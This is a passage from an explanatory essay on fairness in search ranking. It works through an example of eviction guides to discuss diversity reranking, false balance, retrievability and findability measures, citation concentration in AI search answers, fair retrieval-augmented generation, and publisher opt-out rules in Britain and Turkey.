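The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the rule sorts by relevance alone, and lower values penalise repetition more.

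Suppose A, B and C have a similarity of 0.90 to one another, and every other pair of usable guides has a similarity of 0.60. With λ at 0.5, the scores are as follows:

| Guide | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.45** | picked | picked |
| B | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.36 | **0.06** | picked |
| E | 0.35 | 0.05 | **0.05** |

The system shows A, D and E without any information about tenants. Any λ below about 0.62 gives the same list, and any λ above about 0.79 gives A, B and C again.

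The formula can rank a useless document highly if it differs enough from those already selected. F is off topic, so it resembles none of the guides. If its similarity to A is 0.30, it scores 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.125 at the second step, higher than every usable guide. A designer should therefore apply the rule only to documents that are near enough, here within r = 0.35.

Similarity between two guides is also an imperfect sign that they meet the same needs. Suppose the legal aid group wrote D by adapting A, and the two have a similarity of 0.85. D's score at the second step falls to −0.065, the list becomes A, E, B, and tenants in public housing get nothing. If the designer knows the needs behind a query and how common they are, it is better to pick, at each step, the guide that serves the most people the list doesn't yet serve, which again gives A, D and E.

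By the usefulness formula, this list is about 8% less useful than sorting, as is the lottery. Letting A, B and C take turns in first place above D and E lowers usefulness by about 10%, but it also serves every tenant and shows B and C in a third of searches each.

### Viewpoints and false balance

Some queries return sources that differ but can both be right, such as a guide to general procedure and a guide to public housing. On other queries the sources contradict each other. *Toward creating a fairer ranking in search engine results* (Gao and Shah, 2020) describes a Google search for "coffee health" in which every result on the first page was about benefits. Of the first 20 results, 17 were on benefits and 3 on harms. Someone who stopped at the first page could easily conclude that coffee carries no risks.

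Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, make the usual democratic argument that an informed public needs relevant documents from a range of sources and political viewpoints. Voters can't weigh arguments they haven't seen, and those who trust search engines have little reason to look further. In a 2012 survey cited by Gao and Shah, almost two-thirds of adult users thought search engines were fair and unbiased. If rankings can change how undecided people vote, as Epstein and Robertson found, a one-sided first page gives the side it favors an advantage that few voters would notice.

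However, covering every viewpoint can create false balance. Searchers treat a place on a short page as a sign that a source is worth reading, so a weakly supported view gains standing just by appearing there. Suppose a tenant asks whether she has to answer a court summons, and a handful of sites insist that housing courts have no authority over people who reject it. If one of these sites gets one of three places, a third of informed opinion seems to agree. A tenant who believes it may miss her hearing and lose her home. Maximal marginal relevance would make this worse because it favors pages that differ from those already chosen, and a page that disagrees with the others is likely to be worded differently.

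Gao and Shah consider two targets for the mix of viewpoints: an equal number of results for each side, or a number proportional to each side's share of the pages found. If 90 of 100 pages take one side, ten results would be split five to five under the first target and nine to one under the second. The proportional target avoids the worst false balance, but it depends on the number of pages, not the strength of their evidence. If 70% of pages praise coffee, that may be because companies that sell coffee publish a lot. An operator could weight the sides by evidence instead, but it would then have to decide who is right, and many people don't want a search company to do that.

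The conflict between relevance and coverage is probably smaller than it looks. Searchers learn most from the first result for a minority view, which shows them that the view exists and why people hold it. The second to fifth results mostly change how much support the view seems to have. Giving each serious viewpoint one result therefore provides much of the democratic benefit with less distortion of how much support each view has. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are serious, which is easier to do fairly when the dispute is about values, such as whether rent control is just, because no side can claim that the evidence has settled it. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a court can evict a tenant who ignores a summons, a page that gets it wrong has no claim to a place in the results.

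Gao and Shah also tested whether balancing a results page makes it less relevant. They took 100 popular queries from 2019 and collected up to 100 Google results for each. They used a program to sort the results into two groups by wording, then rebuilt the first ten results using the best-ranked pages from each group. On one standard score, which runs from 0 to 1, Google's order got 0.85, proportional shares got 0.90 and equal shares got 0.95. With 50 queries on *New York Times* articles, the scores were 0.51 for BM25's order, 0.56 for proportional shares and 0.58 for equal shares.

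They concluded that balance didn't reduce relevance, but the experiment can't really show this. All three of their relevance scores give extra credit for variety, so a more varied page starts with an advantage. About 80% of the Google results were already relevant, so swapping some for others couldn't reduce relevance much. The groups also weren't viewpoints. For a query about a hurricane, one was mostly forecasts and the other mostly announcements from government and travel agencies.

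Google's results from 2019 also provide little information about the embedding models that many systems now use. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) compared passages that differ in which answer they contain and found that such models can favour well-known answers over rarer or more recent ones. This is harmless when a question has one answer and the model has already learned it, but people have the least need to search for answers to those questions. When several answers are valid, this preference can lower the ranking of less familiar ones. A designer who wants to cover different viewpoints may therefore have to correct the embedding distances as well as the order of the results.

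### Measuring access to a whole collection

A publisher that loses out on one query may do well on others, so a fair judgment of its position has to take in many queries at once. Azzopardi and Vinay proposed a way to do this in *Retrievability* (2008):

retrievability of a document = sum over queries of (weight of the query × 1 if the document is among the first c results, or 0 if it isn't)

The weight reflects how likely people are to send the query. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023), for example, uses the number of users who sent it. If all queries have a weight of 1, the score is the number of queries that return the document in the first c results.

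The idea of measuring document accessibility comes from transport planning, where planners measure how many jobs or shops people can reach from a given place. In *Accessibility in Information Retrieval* (2008, reposted in 2024), Azzopardi and Vinay compare a query to a bus route and the documents to its stops. The cut-off c is how far down the results a user will look, like the distance a passenger is willing to ride. A second version of the measure replaces the cut-off with 1 ÷ rank^β, so that later documents count for less. Neither version accounts for relevance, so a high score may be desirable for a site's front page but undesirable for a spam page.

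To see how unequal the scores are, take a collection of only five documents, ten equally common queries and a page of two results. There are 20 places to share out, and suppose the documents get 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 of them. The Gini coefficient sums up this inequality in one number. With N documents ordered from the lowest score to the highest, and i as a document's position in that order, it is

G = sum over documents of ((2i − N − 1) × score) ÷ (N × sum of the scores)

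| Position i | Score | 2i − N − 1 | Product | Share of all places held so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 15% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 60% |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 100% |

The products add up to 36, so G = 36 ÷ (5 × 20) = 0.36. If every document had a score of 4, the products would cancel out and G would be 0.

The last column gives the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how a population shares its income. It plots the share held by the poorest 20%, 40%, 60% and so on. Perfect equality would give a straight diagonal line, and the curve sags further below it as the shares become more unequal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. Here that is 0.18 ÷ 0.50, or 0.36 again.

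The same formula can measure how unequally the eviction query spreads its exposure over the five usable guides.

| Rule, with three results read | Tenants served | Loss of usefulness | Gini of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C every time | 60% | 0% | 0.49 |
| A, D, E every time | 100% | 8% | 0.49 |
| Lottery | 84% | 8% | 0 |
| A, B or C in turn, then D and E | 100% | 10% | 0.14 |

The first two rules have the same Gini coefficient because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on who holds them. A designer who looked only at this number could not distinguish a page that fails 40% of the tenants from one that fails none.

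### What the numbers look like in real collections

Roy, Carevic and Mayr (2022), in *Studying Retrievability of Publications and Datasets in an Integrated Retrieval System*, measured access in GESIS Search, a German digital library for the social sciences. They ran more than 1.2 million logged queries through BM25. In the first ten results, the Gini coefficient for retrievability was 0.62 for publications and 0.80 for research datasets. About 5% of the publications and 24% of the datasets never reached the first ten for any query. Almost everything appeared in the first 100 for at least one query, but that does little for a dataset's owner if people stop after ten.

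These figures carry weight because real people typed the queries. Most studies instead generate queries from common words and phrases in the documents, and the choice of queries strongly affects the results. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, tested five sets of queries on the same collections with the same scoring formula. On a collection of news articles, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.31 with one artificial set to 0.60 with queries from a 2006 log of AOL searches. On Wikipedia it ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. In every collection the real queries gave the most unequal result, and documents that scored well with one set often scored badly with another. The AOL log is old and doesn't fit these collections perfectly, but artificial queries probably make access look more equal than it is.

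Word matching appears to spread access more evenly than links do, but the size of the difference depends on the queries used. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrievability and PageRank Measures* (Sinha et al., 2023) reports a Gini of 0.54 for retrievability and 0.66 for PageRank on a collection of web pages, and 0.54 and 0.71 on Wikipedia. Those retrievability figures came from artificial queries. With the AOL queries, they rise to 0.65 on the web pages and 0.68 on Wikipedia, which closes most of the gap.

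*From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) notes that a document's retrievability also changes with the embedding model, even when the queries stay the same. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) uses the geometry of the embeddings to predict which documents will fall in the blind spots of embedding search. The usual method needs real or invented queries, but this test can be run before anyone has sent one, so an operator could use it to warn a publisher or change the model while the site is still new.

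### Inequality within a topic

A Gini of zero would be a bad target. Wilkie and Azzopardi (2014) point out in *A Retrievability Analysis* that a system returning documents at random would reach it, and its results would be very poor. Some documents also answer more questions than others. A general guide to eviction is a good answer to dozens of queries, while a guide to eviction from a houseboat may be a good answer to two. In GESIS Search, a few datasets accounted for most of what people downloaded, bookmarked or cited, with a Gini of 0.75. The ranking surely explains part of this, since people can't download what they never see, but some surveys do interest more researchers than others.

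An overall Gini mixes inequality between topics with inequality within them. Suppose a collection has two guides to eviction, each with a retrievability score of 8, and two to houseboat moorings, each with a score of 2. The overall Gini is 0.30, entirely because more people ask about eviction. Now suppose each topic has one guide with a score of 8 and one with a score of 2. The overall Gini is still 0.30, but one publisher on each topic now gets four times the access of its direct rival, which looks like a reason to complain in a way that the first case does not.

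Chang and colleagues separate the two by measuring inequality one topic at a time. A program sorts the queries into groups by meaning, and the researchers then calculate each document's retrievability from the queries in one group only:

retrievability within a topic = average over the topic's queries of 1 ÷ log(1 + rank of the document)

They count the first 100 results of each query, calculate a Gini coefficient for each topic, and report the average, best and worst values across topics. If the score is the plain count of queries, the average within topics would be 0 for the first collection of guides and 0.30 for the second.

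One study compared five retrieval models using about 101,000 real Bing queries, sorted into 5,000 topics, and 8.8 million short passages from web pages. BM25 and SPLADE both match words, but SPLADE uses a trained neural network to weight each word. TCT-ColBERT uses embeddings. The other two models reorder BM25's first 100 results.

| Model | Overall Gini | Average Gini within topics | Gini in the worst topic | Relevance (0 to 1) |
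|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.741 | 0.213 |
| SPLADE | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.580 | 0.446 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.399 | 0.297 | 0.542 | 0.421 |
| BM25, reordered by TCT-ColBERT | 0.447 | 0.283 | 0.720 | 0.371 |
| BM25, reordered by Mono-T5 | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.712 | 0.396 |

SPLADE spreads access most evenly over the whole collection and least evenly within the average topic. A designer who chose a model by the overall Gini would therefore pick the one that does worst within topics, where evenness matters more to rival publishers. The differences within topics are small, though, and depend on how queries are grouped. SPLADE did better relative to the other models when the researchers grouped queries by shared words instead of by meaning.

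The three models that start with BM25 have similar figures for the whole collection and the worst topic, because they all miss any document that BM25's first pass leaves out. A designer would have to change that first pass to give obscure publishers a better chance.

The measure seriously understates inequality because it leaves out passages that no query retrieves. An average topic has about 20 queries, which can retrieve at most 2,000 of the 8.8 million passages. If the rest counted as zero, every topic would have a Gini close to 1, so the reported averages of about 0.3 must cover only the passages that some query in the topic retrieved. A houseboat guide that no query finds doesn't raise the inequality score, although its publisher is the worst off. An auditor would also need to report the share of documents that are never found, as Roy and colleagues did.

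### Findability

A document can have a high retrievability score because it keeps turning up for the wrong people. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023), in *Findability*, count only the queries for which a document is relevant:

findability of a document = average over its relevant queries of (1 ÷ rank of the document, or 0 if it ranks below c)

Findability is an average, not a total, so a guide to houseboats can have a perfect score of 1 if it ranks first for the only two queries it is relevant to. Because popularity doesn't affect the score, equality is a much more reasonable target for findability than for retrievability.

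Suppose D is relevant to two equally common queries, "how to contest an eviction" and "public housing eviction", and people read only the top three results. When the system sorts by relevance, D ranks fourth for the first query and first for the second, so its findability is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the system shows A, D and E for the first query, D ranks second and its findability rises to (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

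*Findability* tested BM25 and two similar formulas on news articles, web pages and the passages that Chang and colleagues later used. BM25's average findability was 0.66 on the half a million news articles and 0.59 on the 8.8 million passages, while the Gini coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.31. This is probably because more documents compete for the same few places in a larger collection. Findability had almost no correlation with retrievability, even when the researchers used the same queries for both. A publisher can therefore appear in many result lists and still be hard to find for the people who need it.

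The weak point is how the researchers decided which queries were relevant. Nobody could write every query for half a million articles, so a program generated them from each document's own words. This works for a person looking for a page she has seen before and whose wording she partly remembers, but not for a tenant who has never seen guide E and uses none of its vocabulary. Real findability is probably lower than these figures, and lowest for publishers whose wording differs from their readers' searches.

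### Does more equal access make results worse?

The evidence doesn't show a general trade-off between equality and the quality of results, even though the random system has perfect equality and terrible results. In 2014, Wilkie and Azzopardi ran about 50 million queries through four scoring formulas on five collections, changing the formulas' settings to see whether a lower Gini went with better or worse results. On traditional scores, such as the share of relevant documents among the first ten, the link between a lower Gini and better results was strong in some cases, weak in others and sometimes reversed. On two newer scores, which take into account how long documents take to read, a lower Gini went with better results in all 40 comparisons, 35 of which were statistically significant.

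The reason seems to be document length. Most of the settings controlled how much a formula favours long documents, and the documents that human judges had marked relevant tended to be longer than average. Favouring long documents therefore improves a traditional score but makes access more unequal. The advantage disappears on a score that accounts for readers' time. The study is good evidence that removing an irrelevant preference can help both publishers and readers, but it can't show that equality in general improves a search system.

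The 2023 findability tests show the same pattern. The formula with the lowest average findability also had the highest Gini coefficient in all three collections. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, SPLADE and TCT-ColBERT had the most relevant results and the most equal access overall, but SPLADE, which led in relevance, also had the highest inequality within topics.

A later study, *Algorithmic Bias* (Wilkie and Azzopardi, 2017), tested whether better systems also make relevant documents easier to find across hundreds of thousands of queries unrelated to the test questions. In eight of nine combinations of formula and collection, the settings that gave better results also made documents that judges had marked as relevant more retrievable than those they had rejected. The researchers expect this to increase overall inequality and warn that it could hurt searches on topics outside the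 test. A formula that favours the kind of document the judges marked as relevant can score well on the test but perform poorly on other topics.

Standard tests would be unlikely to detect that harm. Wilkie and Azzopardi describe an earlier experiment that removed the least retrievable documents from a collection and then measured the quality of the results. With BM25, the experimenters could remove 40–50% of these documents before the scores fell significantly, and with an older formula, up to 80%. This is useful to an operator who wants a smaller index. But the tests cover a limited number of questions, so they can't distinguish a worthless document from one that answers a question outside the test. If the houseboat guide were removed, the few tenants who live on houseboats would find nothing, but the system's score would stay the same.

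## Access when the system writes the answer

All the rules so far produce a list, so a tenant who finds the first guide doesn't fit her case can move on to the second. Many search systems now use retrieval-augmented generation to write an answer instead. They retrieve documents for the query and pass the top few to a language model, which writes one answer from them, usually with links to some of the sources. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode work this way, and so does ChatGPT when it searches the web. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) cites a November 2026 statement by OpenAI that ChatGPT's search volume had reached one-fifth of Google's.

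### What counts as exposure

Retrieval selects which documents the model reads, and the model then selects what the searcher learns from them. People give less attention to lower-ranked results, but a model reads roughly everything it receives and nothing else, so whether a document makes the cut-off matters more than its rank above it.

If the system retrieves three documents for the eviction query, the model writes a good account of general procedure from A, B and C. The other 40% of tenants can't scan down to D, and a fluent answer gives them no sign that anything is missing. If the system retrieves five, the model can add a paragraph on public housing and put everything in plain language, so that one answer serves every tenant, which no single guide could do.

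Publishers' exposure is harder to define. Suppose a thousand tenants ask a question. The model reads all five guides and uses A, D and E, but it links only to A and D, and fifty tenants open a link.

| Guide | Retrieved | Used | Cited | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 40 |
| B | yes | no | no | 0 |
| C | yes | no | no | 0 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| E | yes | yes | no | 0 |
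| Gini | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The operator could truthfully report that it treats the five guides equally, even though three publishers get no readers. Which column matters depends on the publisher's claim. A legal aid group that only wants tenants to know their rights may be content if the model uses its guide. A newspaper funded by advertising needs visits. The publisher of E has the kind of complaint Smith and Archer describe, because people benefit from what it knows without learning that it exists.

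### How concentrated the citations are

Ordinary search, the baseline for comparison, is already uneven. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits, which consistently found that search engines drew their news from a small number of popular outlets.

The broadest comparison suggests that AI answers spread their citations across websites slightly more evenly than traditional search engines spread their results. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and compared the cited sources with the first page of results from Google and Bing. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per response on average, compared with 10.3 for Google and Bing. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its responses and Gemini nothing in 38%. Yet all six had a lower Gini coefficient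 across websites than Google or Bing. The difference was statistically significant for Gemini and Grok against both traditional engines, and for ChatGPT only against Google.

Low citation counts may explain part of this. An engine that cites three websites once each has a Gini coefficient of zero, because the calculation leaves out sites the engine never cites. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low counts help explain the results for Gemini and Grok.

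Wikipedia's position also depends on whether it is measured by the share of queries where it appears or by its share of all the sources shown. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found Wikipedia in Google's ordinary results for 81% of queries and in the citations of Search GPT, OpenAI's search product, for 49%. But Google showed nine or ten results per query, while Search GPT cited a median of three sources. If every Search GPT answer cited three, Wikipedia would make up about 16% of the citations, roughly twice its share of Google's results.

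Citation concentration varies widely between AI systems. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports Gini coefficients from 0.492 for Copilot to 0.648 for ChatGPT. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, ran 500 queries in English and Chinese from Milan in June and July 2026. Google's overviews had a Gini of 0.462 in English and 0.500 in Chinese, while Baidu's Chinese overviews reached 0.895. A single site accounted for 27.1% of Baidu's citations, and its most frequent sources included Baidu's own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service. Such concentration isn't a feature of the Chinese language, since *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the leading site supplied only about 5% of DeepSeek's citations.

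Written answers can cite many sites. The overviews in Li and colleagues' audit showed 15 to 19 different sites on average. However, a site that one system cites often may be absent from another. For the same Chinese queries, Baidu and Google had only 103 of 3,183 cited sites in common. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) likewise found that each platform repeatedly cited a small set of sites, and that most platforms cited many sites that the others rarely or never cited.

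A good position in Google's ordinary results doesn't guarantee a citation in its AI answers. In a test on medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five. Compared with the ordinary results, the overviews included commercial health publishers more often, and academic health systems and government services less often. If legal questions follow the same pattern, a legal aid group could keep its rank and still lose readers to law firms.

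### Who opens the sources

Most people don't check where an answer came from. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that a panel of users clicked a search result on 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They very rarely clicked the sources cited in the overview. The study was observational, and Google may show overviews mainly for questions that need less further reading, so the overviews may not have caused the whole gap.

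Stronger evidence supports this. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduce visits to English Wikipedia from search by about 100 million a month. It also describes a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users in which Agarwal and Sen found that the overviews substantially reduced clicks to other websites.

Shi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Google using the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Almost three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during those ten months.

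These percentages exaggerate the loss to publishers. The paper's totals come to 0.41 outside visits per ChatGPT session and 0.51 per Google query, a much smaller gap, because the few sessions that led to any outside visits led to several each. A session can also replace more than one query, and many sessions involved no web search. The percentages are therefore better evidence about searchers, most of whom never see a source, than about total traffic.

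The visits that ChatGPT sent to websites were less concentrated than Google's. Shi and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of websites' shares of visits. Their version runs from 0, when all shares are equal, to 1, when one website gets every visit. It was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google. Individual households didn't spread their visits more widely with ChatGPT than with Google, and those that followed many links spread them less widely, so the overall evenness probably comes from different households visiting different specialist sites. The share of visits that went to websites that depend on advertising was 27.5 percentage points lower for ChatGPT than for Google.

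### Fair ranking when a model is the reader

A designer could apply the earlier lotteries to retrieval, so that the model reads different documents each time someone asks. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tested whether this makes the answers worse. They used Plackett–Luce sampling, the weighted lottery described earlier, with a different formula for the weights:

weight = e^(score^α), with the scores rescaled to run from 1 to 2

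Kim and Diaz tried α at 1, 2, 4 and 8, with lower values making the draw more random. Among the six eviction documents, A would come first in 24% of draws with α at 1, 40% at 2, 85% at 4 and nearly all at 8. The lottery has no limit like r, so the off-topic F would come first in 9% of draws with α at 1.

The researchers combined three retrieval methods with four language models and tested the resulting twelve systems on seven tasks. For each query, they drew 100 rankings, gave the model the first five documents of each, and averaged the quality of the 100 outputs. They measured quality by how well an output matched a reference answer, using a score suited to the task. They measured fairness with the disparity part of expected exposure, rescaled so that 1 means the model got the same five documents every time and 0 means the documents were chosen uniformly at random.

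They also replaced relevance with usefulness to the model. A document counted as useful if the model produced a better output when given only that document than when given none.

The paper gives detailed results for one classification task and one writing task. When randomness was close to uniform (disparity below 0.2), quality fell significantly in 21 of 24 comparisons. Moderate fairness rarely reduced quality significantly. In the 96 comparisons at the four less random levels, quality rose significantly in 10, fell significantly in one, and showed no clear difference in the other 85.

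A plausible explanation for the occasional gains is that a fixed order may not be the best one, since documents with high retrieval scores can contain distracting material and models are sensitive to where useful information appears. However, I would not conclude much from ten gains, because the comparisons were unpaired and some fairness levels may have had easier queries.

Kim and Diaz found that fairer retrieval usually, but not always, led to fairer citation. They used a second model to check which of the five retrieved documents supported each output. More random retrieval gave the answering model fewer documents it could use. When most of the five were only slightly useful, it relied on one or two, so documents with an equal chance of being retrieved can still have unequal chances of being used.

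The tasks also suited random selection because they drew on a user's own history, such as past articles. In the writing task, about 31% of the documents were useful, so a random draw of five would usually include at least one. On the open web, almost every document is useless for a given query, so a designer would need a limit like r before expecting similar results. Kim and Diaz also warn that in systems that pay their sources, fairer random selection could send money to publishers whose pages didn't help.

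### Wider access for searchers, narrower exposure for publishers

An AI answer can also draw on documents that no searcher would have found. Many systems split a question into several narrower searches and combine the results. If a tenant asks how to contest an eviction, the system might run a separate search for eviction from public housing, where D ranks first. She then gets the rule that applies to her, even though she didn't know to ask for it.

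Zhang and colleagues' results fit this argument. Of the websites in their data, 37% appeared only in the AI engines, which also favoured less popular sites. But they compared six AI engines with only the first page of results from two ordinary ones, so the AI engines had more chances to produce sites the others didn't.

The best experiment on what readers gain is *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 37,561 people who searched The Washington Post's website in late 2024 to one of two groups. One group saw ordinary results, and the other also saw an AI answer above them that cited up to five articles. The ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of what the average reader in the AI group consumed, counting both answers and opened articles, compared with 40.7% in the other group. Readers in the AI group also had more topics in common with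 each other.

These figures count an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, whether or not anyone reads it. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' choices were no less concentrated than before. The gain in breadth for each reader therefore depends on counting the answers.

People in the AI group read 18% less per search but searched 29% more, so they opened about 6% more articles in total. The newspaper kept all the extra activity because every search took place in its own archive. On Google or ChatGPT, the search company would benefit from the extra searches, while publishers would get less reading from each one. Lee and colleagues make this point, and warn that a wider range of topics can still come from a narrow range of publishers.

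The systems compared in Li and colleagues' audit shared few sources, yet their answers to the same questions were fairly similar in meaning, with median similarities between 0.70 and 0.81. This suggests that several sources can support much the same answer. If so, searchers lose little when the system rotates among them. The case for rotation is therefore stronger than it was for lists, where swapping one guide for another changes what the tenant has to read.

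### Opting out in Britain and Turkey

Until recently, publishers that wanted to appear in Google's results had little control over whether Google also used their pages to write answers. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers control the two separately. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers anyone who makes content available on the web, so it protects legal aid groups as well as newspapers.

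Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI training and from grounding, which means using retrieved pages to write an answer. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to opt out a single page or a section of a site. Google may not rank a page lower because its publisher opted out, and the later fair ranking rule reinforces this ban. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly, and must give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. Those figures would partly show publishers how often their pages are cited but not visited.

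Google objected that page-level controls would require constant recrawling and make answers inconsistent. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling. Google later accepted that the controls were feasible but said they would take nine months. The CMA rejected requests for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode because more options could make the choice too complicated. Google also doesn't have to remove content it added to a model before the publisher opted out.

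The rule doesn't set a price. Several publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that opting out may not be a realistic choice, and some wanted the CMA to speed up its work on fair payment. The CMA expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position and says it will bring forward further measures if needed.

Turkey's order covers fewer publishers but goes further on payment. The Competition Board adopted it as an interim measure on 8 October 2026, and the Turkish Competition Authority announced it on 2 November along with a full investigation of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must let news publishers manage or refuse the use of their content in AI features without losing their place in the index or their visibility in search. Contract terms must also reflect the true economic value of the content, according to Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure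 Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, notes that the announcement gives no deadline or technical method.

### What an opt-out does to coverage

An opt-out protects a publisher by removing its material from the answer, and the effect on searchers depends on which other sources the system can use. If B's publisher withdraws, the model can still use A and C to describe general procedure, and no tenant is worse off. If the legal aid group withdraws D, the answer loses the rules on public housing, and the share of tenants it serves falls from 100% to 75%. D still appears in the ordinary results, but that only helps tenants who look below the answer.

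Bargaining power follows the same pattern. B's publisher gains nothing by opting out on its own, because the answer is just as good without B and people have no new reason to visit its site. If A, B and C all opted out, the answer would serve only 40% of the tenants, and Google would have a reason to negotiate. Publishers with close substitutes therefore benefit less from an individual right to opt out than publishers with unique content, unless they can act together.

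The meaning of "economic value" is also unclear for such guides. Kim and Diaz's test gives the model one document at a time, so A, B and C would each count as useful. If a guide's value is instead what the answer would lose without that guide, each of the three is worth nothing, although together they serve most of the tenants. A regulator that wants to pay for guides to general procedure can't rely on the second definition.

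The publishers who leave will probably differ from those who stay. Publishers that depend on advertising lose most when people stop visiting, while charities and public bodies may be happy to inform people through someone else's answer. Companies selling something and groups spreading a message also have good reasons to stay. Answers could become more or less reliable, depending on the topic. Page-level controls should limit the damage, since a newspaper can withhold its investigations and keep its basic guides available.

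A designer can limit it further by showing the ordinary results prominently whenever the answer omits a near document. For the eviction query, a link to D directly below the answer would let tenants in public housing find it and bring the legal aid group its readers.

Coverage could also shrink without an opt-out, though more slowly. Media executives expect search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, according to a Reuters Institute report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google’s AI-generated summaries*. The executives have an interest in the outcome, but some publishers that lose their readers will presumably stop writing. If the legal aid group stops updating D because its funders judge it by visits, the answer will eventually give tenants in public housing outdated rules, which no setting in Google's controls can correct.

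## Choosing how far from the query to reach

An operator can't make the legal aid group keep guide D up to date, but it decides whether tenants see D. D is the fourth-closest guide to the query, so the system can show it on a page of three only by leaving out a closer one. The designer has to decide when that is worth doing.

### When a more distant result is worth showing

Swapping one result for another helps some searchers and may cost others their answer. A rough test compares the two:

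net benefit = share newly served × value of an answer to them − share who lose their answer × cost to them

Replacing C with D on the results page of A, B and C serves another 25% of the tenants. Nobody loses an answer, because A still covers general procedure. The swap helps because the closest results repeat each other and because people who send the same query need different things. If every tenant needed general procedure, D would add nothing, even if it differed greatly from A.

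Variety without a purpose doesn't seem to help. Gao and Shah also tried filling the page at random from the Google results they had collected, which scored 0.84, slightly worse than Google's own order. Random picks in equal numbers from the two topic groups scored 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the best-ranked pages from each group. So a designer should reach further from the query to meet a particular need, and then take the closest document that meets it.

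A more distant result can also be worth showing when the system measures distance badly, as it may for a rare query or an unfamiliar dialect. Even a good measure has some error, and the difference between two documents' distances from the query may be smaller than that error.

Suppose each guide's relevance score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then B has a 39% chance of actually being more relevant than A, and D has a 13% chance of being more relevant than C. E has only a 0.2% chance of being more relevant than A, so the reason to show E has to be that it serves tenants who can't use A.

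### When to stay with the closest result

Someone who types the name of a housing court probably wants the court's website. Putting a different page first would push down the one nearly everyone wants. The first result should therefore stay the same, though varying the results further down does little harm.

The other exception is a search where a worse answer could hurt someone. If a child has swallowed bleach, the parent may act on the first result without reading any others. Losing a good answer might matter a hundred times as much as gaining an ordinary one, so a swap that takes the answer away from 1% of searchers could do more harm than good even if it helps half of them. The closest document also isn't necessarily the safest. For queries like this, an operator should probably give first place to a source that experts have checked, whatever its distance from the query.

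The eviction query is somewhere in between, since a tenant who gets the wrong guide could lose her home. That risk is a reason not to leave her answer to chance, but the system can still show D and E, which are the right guides for 40% of the tenants.

### Weighted sums and minimum standards

One way to build the choice into a system is to add relevance and fairness together. If fairness here means serving more of the tenants, the formula could be

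total = (1 − w) × relevance kept + w × share of tenants served

where "relevance kept" is the page's usefulness score as a fraction of the highest possible score. The weight w determines which page wins.

| Page | Relevance kept | Tenants served | Chosen when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100% | 60% | below 0.08 |
| A, B, D | 98% | 85% | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| A, D, E | 92% | 100% | above 0.29 |

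A weight means little by itself. *Representation Online Matters* (2023), which describes how Pinterest made its image results more varied in skin tone, includes a different weighted sum. It adds 2θ times the total relevance to a score for how much the results differ from one another (the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity table). With the similarities assumed earlier for the eviction guides, this formula picks A, D and E when θ is below about 3; A, B and D when it is between 3 and 9; and A, B and C above that. These are the same three pages of results as before, but nobody could tell from "θ = 5" how much relevance the tenants would lose.

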